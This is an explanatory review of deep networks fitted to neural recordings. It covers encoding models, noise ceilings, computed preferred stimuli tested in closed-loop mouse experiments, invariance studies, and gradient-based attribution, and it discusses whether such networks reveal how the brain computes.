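# Can networks fitted end to end to brain recordings be read for the computations they perform?

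## What is a network fitted end to end to brain recordings?

An encoding model is a function that predicts how a neuron, an electrode or a small block of brain tissue will respond to a stimulus, such as a photograph or a film clip. For decades neuroscientists wrote these functions largely by hand, choosing in advance the features (edges, bars, gratings) they expected a neuron to respond to. Many encoding models are now deep networks. In a network fitted end to end, or a fitted network for short, training sets all the features at once, solely to make the output match the recordings.

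Fitted networks often predict responses better than handwritten models do, and they are also easier to measure than the brain. Nobody can record every cell between the eye and a neuron in the cortex, but a researcher can measure every hidden unit of a network (an element of a layer between the stimulus and the predicted response) under any stimulus. If the hidden units arrive at the response in the way the brain does, reading them would be an easier way to learn how the brain computes it. Berezutskaya, Saive and colleagues (2022), in *How does artificial intelligence contribute to iEEG research?*, a survey of models for electrodes placed inside the human skull, name such an account of neural processing as the ultimate goal of end-to-end models. They also report the long-standing complaint that deep networks are "black-box models", very good at mapping inputs to outputs but hard to interpret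 in between.

### What the recordings measure

The response that a network learns to predict is a quantity that depends on the kind of experiment. Electrodes record spikes, the brief electrical pulses with which neurons signal, with millisecond timing. For *Deep convolutional models improve predictions of macaque V1 responses to natural images* (2019), Cadena, Denfield and colleagues lowered a probe with 32 recording sites into the primary visual cortex (V1) of two awake monkeys. V1 is the first area of the cortex that visual signals reach. The monkeys saw each image for 60 milliseconds, and the researchers counted the spikes that each neuron fired between 40 and 100 milliseconds after the image appeared, so each response is a small whole number. They recorded 262 neurons over 17 sessions, of which 166 responded reliably enough to model.

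Calcium imaging records more neurons, but more slowly. A microscope films a fluorescent marker that brightens when a neuron is active, and software estimates the spiking from the brightness. *OmniMouse* (Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues, 2026) assembled calcium recordings from more than 2.3 million neurons in 73 mice, sampled 6 to 14 times a second.

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks slow changes in blood oxygen in voxels, the small cubes into which the scanner divides the brain. *BOLDreams* (2025) takes its training data from the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which eight people each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 images while being scanned every 1.6 seconds, with voxels 1.8 millimetres across. A voxel of that size holds hundreds of thousands of neurons, and its signal reflects their pooled effect on the blood supply, so a network could predict the signal perfectly without matching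 the activity of any single neuron.

### From one filter to shared features

The simplest encoding model in common use is the linear-nonlinear model. It treats the image as a list of pixel values x and gives the neuron one filter w, a list of weights of the same length. The model multiplies each pixel by its weight, adds up the products and a constant b, and passes the sum through a fixed curve that keeps the predicted firing rate above zero:

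r̂(x) = exp(w · x + b)

This model is easy to read because it contains only a filter, which can be displayed as a picture of the neuron's receptive field, the part and pattern of the stimulus to which the neuron responds. If the picture shows a bright vertical stripe between two dark ones, a bright vertical bar in that place drives the neuron. But many V1 neurons do not work like this. A complex cell responds to a vertical edge whichever side is bright, while a single filter that gives a large positive sum for one of those edges gives a large negative sum for the other.

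Hidden units remove the limit. Prenger, Wu and colleagues (2004), in *Nonlinear V1 responses to natural scenes revealed by neural network analysis*, wrote the predicted response as

r̂ = b₀ + Σᵢ wᵢ · tanh(bᵢ + uᵢ · x)

Each hidden unit i has its own filter uᵢ and its own S-shaped curve (tanh), and the network sums the units' outputs, weighted by wᵢ. With enough hidden units, this formula can approximate any continuous function, but fitting it takes far more data than fitting a single filter. Prenger and colleagues trained a separate network for each of their 34 neurons, using a few minutes of recording from each.

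Modern fitted networks work around the shortage of data by pooling it across neurons. Klindt, Ecker and colleagues (2017), in *Neural system identification for large populations separating "what" and "where"*, use a thought experiment to explain why this works. If ten neurons computed the same function at ten known places in the visual field, a researcher could shift the images to line the neurons up and have ten times as much data for that function. Real neurons differ and their positions are unknown, so Klindt and colleagues built a network that learns both what each neuron computes and where in the visual field it responds.

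Its core is a stack of convolutional layers, which slide the same small filters over the whole image and so compute each feature at every position. All the neurons share the core. Its output is a set of feature maps c(i, j, k), the strength of feature k at position (i, j). Each neuron then has a private readout that consists of two short lists: a spatial mask m(i, j) for where its receptive field lies, and feature weights w(k) for what it responds to there. The prediction for one neuron is

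r̂ = f( Σ m(i, j) · w(k) · c(i, j, k) + b )

where the sum runs over all positions and features, and f is an output curve that keeps the rate from going negative. The saving is large. In the version that Cadena and colleagues later fitted to monkey V1, the core produced 32 feature maps on a grid of 28 by 28 positions. A free weight for every feature at every position would cost 25,088 weights per neuron, against 816 for a mask and a feature list. The factorised readout is also too simple to do much computing of its own, which pushes the nonlinear work into the shared core.

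On recordings from 260 mouse V1 neurons, the factorised network's predictions correlated with the average responses to unseen images at 0.50, compared with 0.43 for a similar network with an unrestricted readout and 0.36 for a linear-nonlinear model. Klindt and colleagues also proposed treating each neuron's feature weights as a barcode of its cell type. This worked in a simulation with two types of artificial neuron, where each neuron's weights picked out one feature, and that feature was the average filter of its type. They added that any other filters spanning the same space would have predicted the responses equally well, so the fit to the responses had not selected the readable solution. It was selected by a penalty on the summed absolute size of the weights, which pushes most of them towards zero.

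### Training and scoring

Training adjusts the core and all the readouts together, in small steps, to reduce a loss. One common choice is the squared error, (y − r̂)², between the observed response y and the prediction. For spike counts most groups prefer the Poisson loss,

loss = Σ ( r̂ − y · log r̂ )

with the sum over all images. It is smallest when prediction and count agree, and it allows for the fact that strong responses vary more from trial to trial than weak ones. Suppose that a model predicts 4 spikes where the neuron fired 2, and 22 where it fired 20. The squared error is 4 in both cases. The Poisson loss lies about 0.61 above its minimum for the weak response and only 0.09 above it for the strong one. The choice is not a detail: in a large model of mouse visual cortex, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus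 types*, found that the Poisson loss gave 9.6% better predictions than squared error.

Researchers then score the network on stimuli held out of training. A neuron fires a different number of spikes each time the same image appears, and a model given only the image cannot predict this trial-to-trial variation. The best score any such model could reach is called the noise ceiling.

Take a neuron whose spike counts have a variance of 10 over the whole experiment. When the experimenter repeats a single image, the counts still scatter around their mean with a variance of 6. Only the remaining 4 can come from the stimulus, so a perfect model would account for 40% of the total variance. Now take a real model with a mean squared error of 8. It accounts for 20% of the total, which sounds poor and is half of what is possible. Cadena and colleagues compute this corrected score, the fraction of explainable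 variance explained, as

1 − (mean squared error − noise variance) / (total variance − noise variance)

which for the example is 1 − (8 − 6) / (10 − 6) = 0.5. In their 166 neurons the stimulus accounted for only 28.5% of the variance on average. Other groups, Wang and colleagues among them, divide the correlation between prediction and response by the highest correlation that a perfect model could achieve. Correlations look more flattering than variances, since a normalised correlation of 0.7 corresponds to roughly half of the explainable variance.

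### Fitted and task-optimised networks

Deep features for an encoding model can also come from a task-optimised network, which needs no brain data until the last step. The network is first trained on a task such as naming the object in a photograph. Researchers then freeze it, present the experiment's images to it, and fit only a readout from one of its layers to the neurons. Cadena and colleagues tested both approaches on the same monkey neurons, alongside two older models. These were the linear-nonlinear model and a bank of Gabor filters, the striped patches that textbooks use to describe V1 receptive fields, with added terms to capture complex cells' insensitivity to the position of the stripes.

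| Model | Origin of its features | Explainable variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Linear-nonlinear | One filter per neuron, fitted | 16.3% |
| Gabor filter bank | Written by hand | 45.6% |
| Fitted network, three convolutional layers | Learned from the V1 recordings | 49.8% |
| VGG-19, fifth of sixteen convolutional layers | Learned from object recognition | 51.6% |

Cadena and colleagues took the result as support for explaining early vision by high-level goals such as recognising objects, but it is weak evidence for that. The fitted network had no such goal, yet it came within two points of VGG-19. It might have improved with more images, since it needed all of them to reach its score, whereas VGG-19 needed only a fifth. Both networks beat the handwritten filters by only four to six points, and even the best model left almost half of the explainable variance unexplained.

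To find out why the deep networks predicted responses better than the Gabor filters, Cadena and colleagues ran an in silico experiment, meaning an experiment on the model instead of the animal. They showed the fitted network striped patches with many orientations and stripe positions and worked out each model neuron's tuning. The network's advantage over the Gabor filters was unrelated to how sharply a neuron was tuned to orientation or whether it was a complex cell. They suggested that the Gabor filters might lack something general such as divisive normalisation, in which the activity of a pool of neurons scales down each neuron's response, but they could not test the idea. Although they could inspect every weight in the network, they could not identify the computation that made it the better predictor.

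Since 2019, the balance between the two approaches has shifted as more data has become available. Wang and colleagues write that data-driven models are now surpassing task-driven ones. Many groups combine the two. In *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex*, Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf (2026) tested more than 600 vision networks on eight sets of monkey and human recordings. They found that further training on images eventually stops improving predictions of the recordings. Additional training on brain data helped only a little, raising the average noise-corrected correlation of one standard network from 0.529 to 0.535. They caution that "improved predictivity alone does not establish mechanistic correspondence".

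The mixtures also make the term "digital twin" ambiguous. Many papers use it for any network accurate enough to stand in for recorded neurons in simulated experiments. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) applies it to two models of monkey cortex. The V1 model uses an image network with its first layer adjusted to fit the recorded responses. The model of V4, an area further along the visual pathway, takes its features unchanged from a network trained to classify photographs, so the recordings did not shape its hidden units, however well it predicts responses.

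### From single neurons to millions

Researchers were fitting networks to neurons before deep learning. In 1992, Sidney Lehky, Terrence Sejnowski and Robert Desimone used multilayer networks to predict how neurons in monkey V1 respond to complex patterns, and Brian Lau, Garrett Stanley and Yang Dan used the method a decade later. Prenger and colleagues adapted it to natural images in 2004. To make the fitting feasible, they reduced each image to 25 numbers, started every network with 12 hidden units and pruned whatever the data did not support.

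They then inspected the trained networks and found orientation tuning, direction selectivity and the complex cell's insensitivity to stripe position. When they wrote these properties into an explicit model, its predictions improved. This is the goal of this line of research. The result is an encouraging precedent, although physiologists already knew all of these properties and so knew what to look for.

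Around 2016 and 2017, several groups modeling the retina and mouse V1 began to share features between neurons, and the core-and-readout design of Klindt and colleagues came out of that work. *V1T* (2023) replaced the convolutional core with a transformer, the architecture behind language models. Wang and colleagues trained one core on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, froze it, and fitted only the remaining parts to new animals. Networks trained from scratch on a new mouse needed more than an hour of recording to reach the accuracy that the shared core gave with less than 30 minutes.

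*OmniMouse* is fitted to recordings from 2.3 million neurons, the most so far. Its accuracy keeps rising with more data but levels off with larger models, so a shortage of recordings still limits the fit. *OmniMouse* can also take the activity of other neurons as input. Its predictions then no longer depend only on the stimulus, and a good score may reflect how neurons vary together as much as how they process an image.

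### Four claims about a neuron

Reading a fitted network can mean using it to make at least four kinds of claim: which stimuli drive a neuron (selectivity), which intermediate features exist on the way from the eye to that neuron (representation), how those features combine to produce the response (algorithm), and which cells and synapses carry out the steps (circuit).

A complex cell shows how much these differ. One such cell might respond to a small patch of vertical stripes, wherever the bright stripes fall within the patch. The usual textbook description gives it two vertical filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart. If the filters' outputs for an image are E and O, the cell's response is E² + O², so outputs of 3 and 4 give a response of 25. Suppose a researcher fits a network to this cell and computes its preferred stimulus (the image that drives the model neuron hardest),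 which turns out to be a patch of vertical stripes. If the cell fires as predicted when the animal is shown that image, the claim about selectivity is well supported.

Recordings from this cell cannot establish the claim about representation. Another pair of filters, with stripes an eighth of a cycle further along, has outputs (E + O)/√2 and (E − O)/√2, here 4.95 and −0.71, and their squares also add up to 25. The two pairs give exactly the same sum for every possible image, so we could not use the cell's responses to tell which pair is right.

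The experiment also doesn't show which algorithm the cell uses. Suppose the brain has a row of vertical filters with stripes in every position, and the cell takes the largest output in the row and squares it. The largest output is √(E² + O²), which is 5, so the cell's response is again 25. The textbook cell adds E² and O² instead, but the two cells respond identically to every stimulus. The experiment doesn't identify the circuit either. The squaring and adding might take place in separate neurons that converge on the complex cell, in the branches of the complex cell itself, or in a loop of complex cells that excite one another.

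The example assumes that the researcher knows the response to every image, whereas a preferred stimulus is only one point on the function from images to responses. Prenger and colleagues had already observed that infinitely many nonlinear models can fit the kind of function that governs a neuron. *Modeling Visual Cortex with Layerwise Multiscale Manifold Capacity Maximization* (2026) makes the same point about current networks, that two models with identical predictions for all images may hold the underlying information in different formats. Lima, Beyeler and colleagues (2026) found such differences in practice. In *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction*, they trained a family of networks on the same mouse V1 recordings, and some with similar prediction scores had differently tuned hidden units.

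The other three claims therefore need evidence besides the fit. Recordings from cells earlier in the pathway can support a claim about representation, if those cells behave like the hidden units. Attribution methods such as integrated gradients can assign each hidden unit a share of a predicted response. This provides evidence about the network's algorithm, but doesn't show whether the brain uses the same one. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examines the network of Wang and colleagues and concludes that the network is only a "partial digital twin" because it processes stimuli over time differently from the mouse.

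Working out the circuit requires anatomy and experiments that switch off identified cells, and Lima and colleagues say that digital twins are not circuit-level models. Wang and colleagues have come closest so far, with a network that predicted the anatomical types of excitatory neurons in the MICrONS dataset. That dataset contains recordings and nanometre-scale anatomy for more than 70,000 neurons of mouse visual cortex. The result links a neuron's responses to its type but does not show which cells perform which step of the computation.

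## What do computed preferred stimuli reveal?

Researchers compute a preferred stimulus by activation maximisation. They hold the trained network's weights fixed and adjust an image or video until the predicted response of one model neuron stops rising. Computer scientists use the same technique, called feature visualisation, to see what the units of image-recognition networks respond to. In a network fitted to brain recordings, the model neuron corresponds to a real one, so researchers can check the result by showing the stimulus to the animal and measuring whether that neuron fires as predicted.

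### Gradient ascent on the stimulus

The computer usually starts from an image of random noise. It calculates the gradient of the predicted response, a list that gives, for each pixel, how much the response would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. It then adds a small multiple of the gradient to the image and repeats the calculation on the new image:

x ← x + η · ∇r̂(x)

where η sets the size of the step.

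The complex cell from the previous section shows why this rule is not enough by itself. Its response is E² + O², where E and O are the outputs of its two striped filters. If an image is a mixture of only those two striped patterns, the pair (E, O) describes it fully. The gradient is (2E, 2O), so adding half of it doubles both numbers. Starting from (0.3, 0.4), the search moves to (0.6, 0.8) and then to (1.2, 1.6), and the response rises from 0.25 to 1 to 4. The stripes keep their shape while their contrast grows without limit.

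Researchers therefore fix the contrast. If they cap E² + O² at 1, the search stops at (0.6, 0.8). A search that starts at (0.4, −0.3) stops at (0.8, −0.6), where the response is also 1. This is the same patch with its stripes shifted by a quarter of a cycle. So the picture depends on the starting noise as well as on the cell.

When the search covers thousands of pixels instead of two numbers, the main problem is fine-grained noise. In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues suppress it by averaging the gradient over four networks trained from different random weights. They also filter the fine detail out of each gradient and blur the image after every step, reducing the blur as the search goes on. They chose the strength of the gradient filter by looking at the resulting images, so the smoothness of the published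 images is partly their choice.

A generative prior constrains the image more strongly. The search adjusts the input to a second network, a generator that turns short lists of numbers into images, so it can find only images that the generator can produce. *Visual prototypes in the ventral stream are attuned to complexity* uses a generator trained to turn the activity of an image-recognition network back into photographs. The responses of a recorded site in the brain guide that search directly, without a fitted network. The resulting images contain contours, colours and textures that can look like parts of objects. Some of that resemblance comes from the generator, which was trained on photographs of objects.

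The preferred stimulus also depends on the objective used to compute it. In *A chromatic feature detector in the retina signals visual context changes*, Höfling, Szatko and colleagues (2024) searched for short film clips that maximise a retinal cell's average response over 0.66 seconds. For cells that respond only briefly to each change, the best clips flicker, because these cells need repeated stimulation to stay active for the whole window. When the researchers shortened the window, the flicker disappeared. A reader who did not know about the window might mistake the flicker for something the cell detects.

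Stopping rules also vary. Walker and Sinz run the search until it converges. In *Probabilistic neural transfer function estimation with Bayesian system identification*, Wu, Valera and colleagues (2024) take 100 steps and keep the image with the highest predicted response. Some groups aim for a chosen firing rate instead of the maximum, which leaves more of the starting noise in the image.

Running such a search on artificial cells with known filters tests whether it finds the right picture. Ukita, Yoshida and Ohki (2019), in *Characterisation of nonlinear receptive fields of visual neurons by convolutional neural network*, simulated 30 simple cells, 70 complex cells and 10 cells that respond to a striped patch at any orientation. They fitted a network to each cell's noisy responses to 2,200 natural images, then ran the search from 100 starting points for each simple or complex cell and 1,000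 for each of the others. The resulting pictures closely matched the filters that had generated the responses. For the simple and complex cells, the correlation between true and recovered orientation was 0.92. Complex cells yielded shifted copies of one patch and the orientation-tolerant cells yielded rotated copies, although neither property was built into the network. But Ukita and colleagues first discarded the 35 of 110 cells whose responses the network predicted poorly, so the test shows that the method works when the fit is good.

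### Showing the pictures to the neurons

A real neuron has no known filter to compare with its computed preferred stimulus, so Walker and Sinz tested the stimuli in an experiment they call an inception loop. On the first day they showed 5,100 natural images to an awake mouse and recorded more than 2,000 neurons in the upper layers of V1. Overnight they fitted the networks and computed the preferred stimuli. On the following days they found the same neurons again under the microscope and showed the mouse each computed stimulus 20 times. They did this for 150 neurons in each of five mice.

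Many of the preferred stimuli contained sharp corners, checkerboards or curved strokes instead of the striped Gabor patches that standard models of V1 predict. To test whether the neurons really preferred these shapes, Walker and Sinz compared each preferred stimulus with four other images. The first was the neuron's linear filter, taken from a version of the network without its internal nonlinearities. The second was the Gabor patch that the network ranked highest for that neuron. The other two were versions of the best natural image from a search of 5,000 new photographs, one cropped to the region of the preferred stimulus and one uncropped. They equalised brightness and contrast for all but the uncropped photograph.

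| Comparison image | Neurons tested | Preferred stimulus gave the stronger response | Significantly stronger | Significantly weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear filter | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best natural image, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same natural image, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The Gabor comparison matters most, because the standard models of both simple and complex cells predict that a Gabor patch is the best stimulus. That prediction was clearly wrong for 93 of 150 neurons. The computed stimuli's advantage over natural images is less certain. For the cropped images, it was significant in only a third of the neurons, and a larger collection of photographs might have included better ones. All three comparisons with 150 neurons come from a single mouse.

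The counts also do not describe V1 as a whole, because Walker and Sinz did not sample neurons at random. They kept cells that responded reliably and that both the deep network and the linear version predicted well, then took those for which the deep network had the largest advantage. This is a sensible way to look for nonlinear selectivity. The experiment cannot prove that an image is a neuron's true optimum, only that it drives the neuron more strongly than the alternatives tried.

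Ukita and colleagues applied their own method to mouse V1 and described the preferred stimuli as Gabor-like. Their report conflicts less with Walker and Sinz's than it seems to, because the median correlation between a preferred stimulus and the best-fitting Gabor patch was 0.77, which leaves about 40% of the variation between pixels unexplained. Walker and Sinz also showed that the departures from the Gabor shape make neurons fire more.

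A preferred stimulus differs from a linear filter even when both come from the same neuron. Suppose that a cell responds to a bar of contrast a and a neighbouring dot of contrast b, and that its response is

r = 3 + a + 2ab

In a set of images where the dot is dark as often as it is bright, the last term averages out, and the best linear filter contains only the bar. If the total contrast is fixed so that a² + b² = 1, the bar alone gives a response of 4, while a bar of 0.81 with a dot of 0.59 gives about 4.8. The filter therefore describes the cell's average behaviour, while the preferred stimulus describes its behaviour at the peak. Walker and Sinz found the same difference in their data. The preferred stimuli drove the neurons harder than the real linear filters did, but predicted responses to natural images less well when used as linear filters themselves.

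### A colour-sensitive cell in the retina

The mouse experiment tested the method in a well-studied area. Höfling and colleagues used the method to look for a property nobody had described in a particular cell. The mouse retina sends signals to the brain through about 40 types of ganglion cell, and the function of some is uncertain. Mouse photoreceptors are sensitive to green and ultraviolet light, so the researchers filmed outdoor scenes in those two colours and played the clips to isolated retinas. They recorded 8,388 cells and could assign 3,527 to one of 32 known groups.

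The fitted network's predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the cells' average responses to unseen clips, compared with 0.38 for a linear-nonlinear model. Its preferred stimuli also matched known physiology, which was a useful check before the researchers looked for anything new. Cells known to prefer large spots had preferred stimuli with large centres, and cells known to prefer fast or slow flicker had correspondingly fast or slow clips.

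For most groups, the best clip brightened or darkened in both colours together. The exception was the transient suppressed-by-contrast cell, for which the network predicted that the best stimulus darkens in green while it brightens in ultraviolet. Further recordings from isolated retinas confirmed that these cells respond very selectively to that combination. In the outdoor films, the same change occurs when the view moves from the ground to the sky, and these cells detected the transition more reliably than any other type. Höfling and colleagues suggest that the cells signal to the rest of the visual system whether the mouse is looking at ground or sky, which would help it interpret a growing dark shape.

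A prediction and a direct test of it support the colour preference. The proposed role in behaviour is more speculative because the recordings came from retinas removed from mice.

### Different images that drive the same neuron

A single preferred image cannot show which changes a neuron tolerates. Walker and Sinz restarted their search from different noise images and got nearly the same picture each time. They inferred that the selected cells had few obvious invariances, meaning changes to the image that leave the response high. But a search for the maximum will keep returning to the same image even if a continuous range of other images excites the neuron almost as strongly.

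In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, Ding, Tran and colleagues (2026) computed 20 images per neuron. The images differ from one another as much as possible, pixel by pixel, while each keeps the neuron's predicted response at 85% or more of the maximum. On simulated cells, the method produced near-identical patches for simple cells and shifted stripes for complex cells, as expected.

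Ding and colleagues then showed the images to the real neurons. Across 500 neurons in eight mice, the varied images produced on average 75% of the response to the preferred stimulus, somewhat less than the predicted 85%. The team also made control images by changing the preferred stimulus in random directions, keeping every control closer to it, in pixel terms, than any of the varied images. These controls produced only 55% of the response to the varied images. The neurons therefore tolerate particular changes, while smaller changes in random directions weaken their responses much more.

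Mouse vision is blurry, so the animal might not have been able to tell the varied images apart. To check, the researchers trained a classifier to identify which of two such images the mouse had seen from the activity of all the recorded neurons. For the median pair, the classifier was right in 80% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing.

In many neurons the images shared an unexpected structure. One part of the receptive field always contained the same pattern, while the other contained pieces from different places in a single texture. Ding and colleagues call this bipartite invariance. They tested it by building new images with a fixed part copied from the preferred stimulus and a variable part cut at random from a texture. These produced 86% of the response to the original varied images, while images in which the texture filled the whole receptive field produced 31%. The response also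 fell when either part did not match the neuron, to 55% with random natural patches in the fixed part and to 74% with another neuron's texture in the variable part.

The variable part usually preferred finer detail than the fixed part. Ding and colleagues propose that such neurons help find the edges of objects, where a fine texture often meets a coarse one. To test this, they filled the outlines of birds and their backgrounds with stripes of different widths and directions. In the model, 99.1% of V1 neurons responded most to an image that contained a boundary, compared with 17% of simulated simple cells. They ran this test only on the fitted network, so the idea has weaker support than the two-part structure, which the recordings support.

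Researchers can also step against the gradient to find a neuron's least-preferred stimulus. The result means little for a neuron that is almost silent at rest, because countless images will leave it silent. But a neuron that fires steadily can signal something by firing less. *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* describes cells that fire more for one feature and less for another, based on recordings from mice and from monkey V1 and V4, with up to 20,000 stimulus-response pairs for each monkey neuron. A preferred stimulus for one of these cells shows only the feature that increases its firing.

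### When no one can go back to the animal

Many published preferred stimuli have never been tested on real neurons. Kindel, Christensen and Zylberberg (2019), in *Using deep learning to probe the neural code for images*, fitted networks to 355 units in the V1 of anaesthetised monkeys. They used recordings that another group had made public, so they could not show new images to the same cells. The noise-corrected correlation between predicted and actual firing rates averaged 0.56. An earlier version, *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (2017), reported that predictions for 54 of the 355 units (15%) came within 10% of the best achievable. The 2019 version omits that figure, and its average correlation before noise correction is 0.49, compared with 0.56 in the 2017 version.

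Kindel and colleagues show the computed preferred images for four of the best-predicted units. One unit preferred a spot with a contrasting surround and another a Gabor patch, both as textbooks describe. The other two preferred textures spread across the whole image, with no clear location. The network's predictions for these two had the highest correlations of the four with measured firing rates, 0.91 and 0.90, so a poor fit is not the obvious explanation. If these units really prefer such textures, V1 contains a kind of selectivity that the standard account leaves out.

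These pictures could have arisen in at least three other ways. First, the experiment used only about 180 of its 270 photographs to adjust each network's weights, while each image had 1,089 pixels. Second, distant parts of a photograph tend to vary together, so the network may have learned to use pixels that the neuron ignores. It would still predict responses to other photographs correctly. Third, the network's final layers connected every position to every unit, with nothing to favour a compact receptive field.

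Another possibility is that some units were not single neurons. The 2017 version describes all units as well isolated, but the 2019 version reports that some were small clusters of cells that the electrode could not separate. The network predicted the best-isolated neurons at 0.41 and the remaining mixture of clusters and single cells at 0.64, so a group chosen for good predictions probably contains clusters. If several neighbours with different receptive fields contribute to one signal, an image that drives the signal may well have features in several places.

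The search could also be responsible. Kindel and colleagues started from a noise image and adjusted it to move the predicted rate towards a target between the 20th and 80th percentiles of the unit's range. They don't mention smoothing. If changing a pixel doesn't affect the predicted response, the starting noise remains in that pixel.

Some of these explanations could be checked without an animal. Researchers could repeat the search from other starting images and with separately trained networks, and see which parts of the texture recur. They could also simulate neurons with small receptive fields, fit the same network to their responses to the same 270 photographs, and count how often the search still produces a spread-out texture. But the decisive test needs a new recording, in which the experimenter shows a well-isolated neuron the full texture and a version cropped to its receptive field.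 If the full texture drives the neuron no harder than the cropped one, the outer part of the picture is an artefact. Until someone does this, I would treat the two textures as a hypothesis about V1.

### How far the pictures depend on the model

Limited data leave many settings of the weights that fit about equally well, and each setting gives its own preferred stimulus. Wu and colleagues measure the spread. Their network learns a mean and a standard deviation for every weight in place of a single value. Training balances two terms,

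loss = β · (distance from prior) − (expected log-likelihood of the recordings)

where the prior is a distribution that favours weights near zero, and β sets how strongly it pulls. After training, the researchers draw 100 sets of weights at random and compute a preferred stimulus from each. If a faint patch beside the main pattern appears in nearly all 100 pictures, the data support it. If it comes and goes, they do not.

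Wu and colleagues tested the method on two sets of mouse V1 recordings, with 103 and 161 neurons. Models whose preferred stimuli varied more also tended to predict responses less well. In simulated experiments with little training data, the method produced images that drove the neurons more strongly than those from conventional networks. Wu and colleagues did not show the images to mice. The method also measures variation only across the weights of one architecture, so an error that the architecture causes in every sample would not show up as uncertainty.

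The pictures can also vary because the cell responds equally well to different images. Even with a perfect model of the complex cell described earlier, searches from different starting images would return stripes in different positions, and their average would be a uniform grey. One way to check whether the cell or the networks cause the variation is to show every picture to every sampled network. If all the networks respond strongly to all the pictures, the cell tolerates the differences, but if each responds only to the picture computed from it, the networks model the cell differently.

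A more basic objection comes from computer vision. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks in which a unit behaves normally on photographs, but its feature visualisation shows whatever picture the researchers chose. This works because the images generated during the search for a preferred stimulus look unlike photographs, so a network can process the two kinds of image along different routes. The researchers also found signs that ordinary networks process the two kinds differently, and proved that feature visualisation is reliable only for a very narrow class of functions.

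Fitted networks can have the same problem, since they usually learn from natural images and the search then moves to images unlike those. For the recorded neurons, though, the closed-loop experiment is a good safeguard, because an image that reflected only a quirk of the network would be unlikely to excite the real cell. Ding and colleagues have since tested the model side by repeating the synthesis for 97 neurons with new starting images, newly trained networks, a different measure of variety, another search method and another network architecture. Each time, the new images for a neuron resembled its original images far more than they resembled the images for other neurons.

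A researcher can compute a preferred stimulus for a hidden unit as easily as for an output unit, but there is no corresponding recorded cell to test the stimulus on. The stimulus may describe the hidden unit correctly and still correspond to nothing in the brain.

### From selectivity to the steps behind it

Ding and colleagues looked for those steps in anatomy. Physiologists have long proposed that neurons build up invariance by combining inputs from less tolerant cells. The researchers tested this within the upper layers of V1 by comparing 706 connected pairs of neurons in the MICrONS dataset with pairs whose branches ran close together without forming a synapse. Their index of invariance rose by 0.16 from the sending to the receiving neuron in connected pairs and by 0.14 in the others.

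The difference is small and is based on 19 sending neurons. The receiving neurons were no more invariant on average than the unconnected ones. The less invariant senders formed more synapses for the same length of shared path. The invariance scores are also uncertain, because they came from a network fitted to the output of a digital twin. In three other mice, scores obtained this way correlated at only 0.46 with scores from networks fitted directly to recorded responses to photographs. The result is consistent with the old proposal, but it does not show how any neuron computes its two-part preference.

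Preferred stimuli cannot show how the brain computes a neuron's response, even when recordings confirm that they drive the neuron strongly. When two architectures with different hidden layers yield nearly the same images for a neuron, we gain confidence that the images describe its selectivity. But because the images are so similar, we cannot use them to decide which architecture, if either, computes the response as the brain does.

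## What can attribution methods say about hidden units?

An attribution method divides a network's predicted response among the parts that produced it, which can be elements of the stimulus, such as pixels, or the hidden units of one layer. Attributions to hidden units show how the network arrives at its response to any chosen stimulus, whereas a preferred stimulus shows what drives a neuron most strongly. Attribution methods build on the gradient, which is also used to search for preferred stimuli.

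### Receptive fields that change with the stimulus

In a linear model, the gradient equals the model's filter for every stimulus. In a deep network, the gradient varies with the stimulus, so it works as a receptive field that changes from one moment to the next. For the complex cell with response E² + O², the gradient is 2E times the first striped filter plus 2O times the second. When an image gives E = 1 and O = 0, the gradient has the stripes of the first filter. When an image gives E = 0 and O = 1, the stripes are shifted by a quarter of a cycle.

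*Estimating and interpreting nonlinear receptive field of sensory neural responses* (Keshishian, Akbari and colleagues, 2020) applied this idea to human hearing. Five epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains for treatment listened to half an hour of stories. The researchers kept the 97 electrodes that responded to speech. Of these, 50 were in Heschl's gyrus, which contains the primary auditory cortex, and 47 were in the superior temporal gyrus, which is mostly nonprimary. For each electrode, they fitted a separate network to predict its activity from the last 400 milliseconds of sound, represented as a grid of frequencies and times.

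Their networks consist of rectified linear units, which output zero when their summed input is negative and pass it on unchanged when it is positive. For any sound, the researchers can delete the units at zero and multiply the remaining weights together, layer by layer, to get a single linear filter. This filter is also the gradient of the network's prediction with respect to the sound. Because the hidden units have no thresholds, applying the filter to the sound reproduces the prediction exactly, apart from a constant added at the output.

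The networks predicted the activity better than a fixed linear filter at 87 of the 97 electrodes. On average they explained an extra 7% of the noise-corrected variance in Heschl's gyrus and 13% in the superior temporal gyrus. Keshishian and colleagues then looked through the changing filters and saw three patterns:

- Gain change: the filter keeps its shape but grows or shrinks. The two regions did not differ significantly in this.
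- Temporal hold: the filter stays on one event in the sound as the event recedes into the past. A fixed filter cannot do this, because it always looks back by the same delay. The hold lasted about 100 milliseconds in Heschl's gyrus and 157 in the superior temporal gyrus.
- Shape change: the filter responds to a different pattern of frequencies and times. A measure of variety, which would be 1 for a filter that never changed shape, averaged 38.8 in Heschl's gyrus and 46.8 in the superior temporal gyrus.

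Together, measures of the three patterns predicted how much the deep network improved the fit to an electrode's recordings, with a correlation of 0.76. The filters also changed little when the researchers retrained the networks from other random weights. They masked any part of a filter that did not have the same sign in at least 19 of 20 networks, each fitted with a different twentieth of the data left out.

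It is less clear what the patterns mean for the brain. An electrode picks up many neurons at once, so a filter may change shape because different neurons dominate the signal at different moments, even if each neuron's receptive field stays fixed. The shape changes were also mostly gradual. When the researchers grouped each electrode's filters by similarity, about 85% of electrodes had only one main group.

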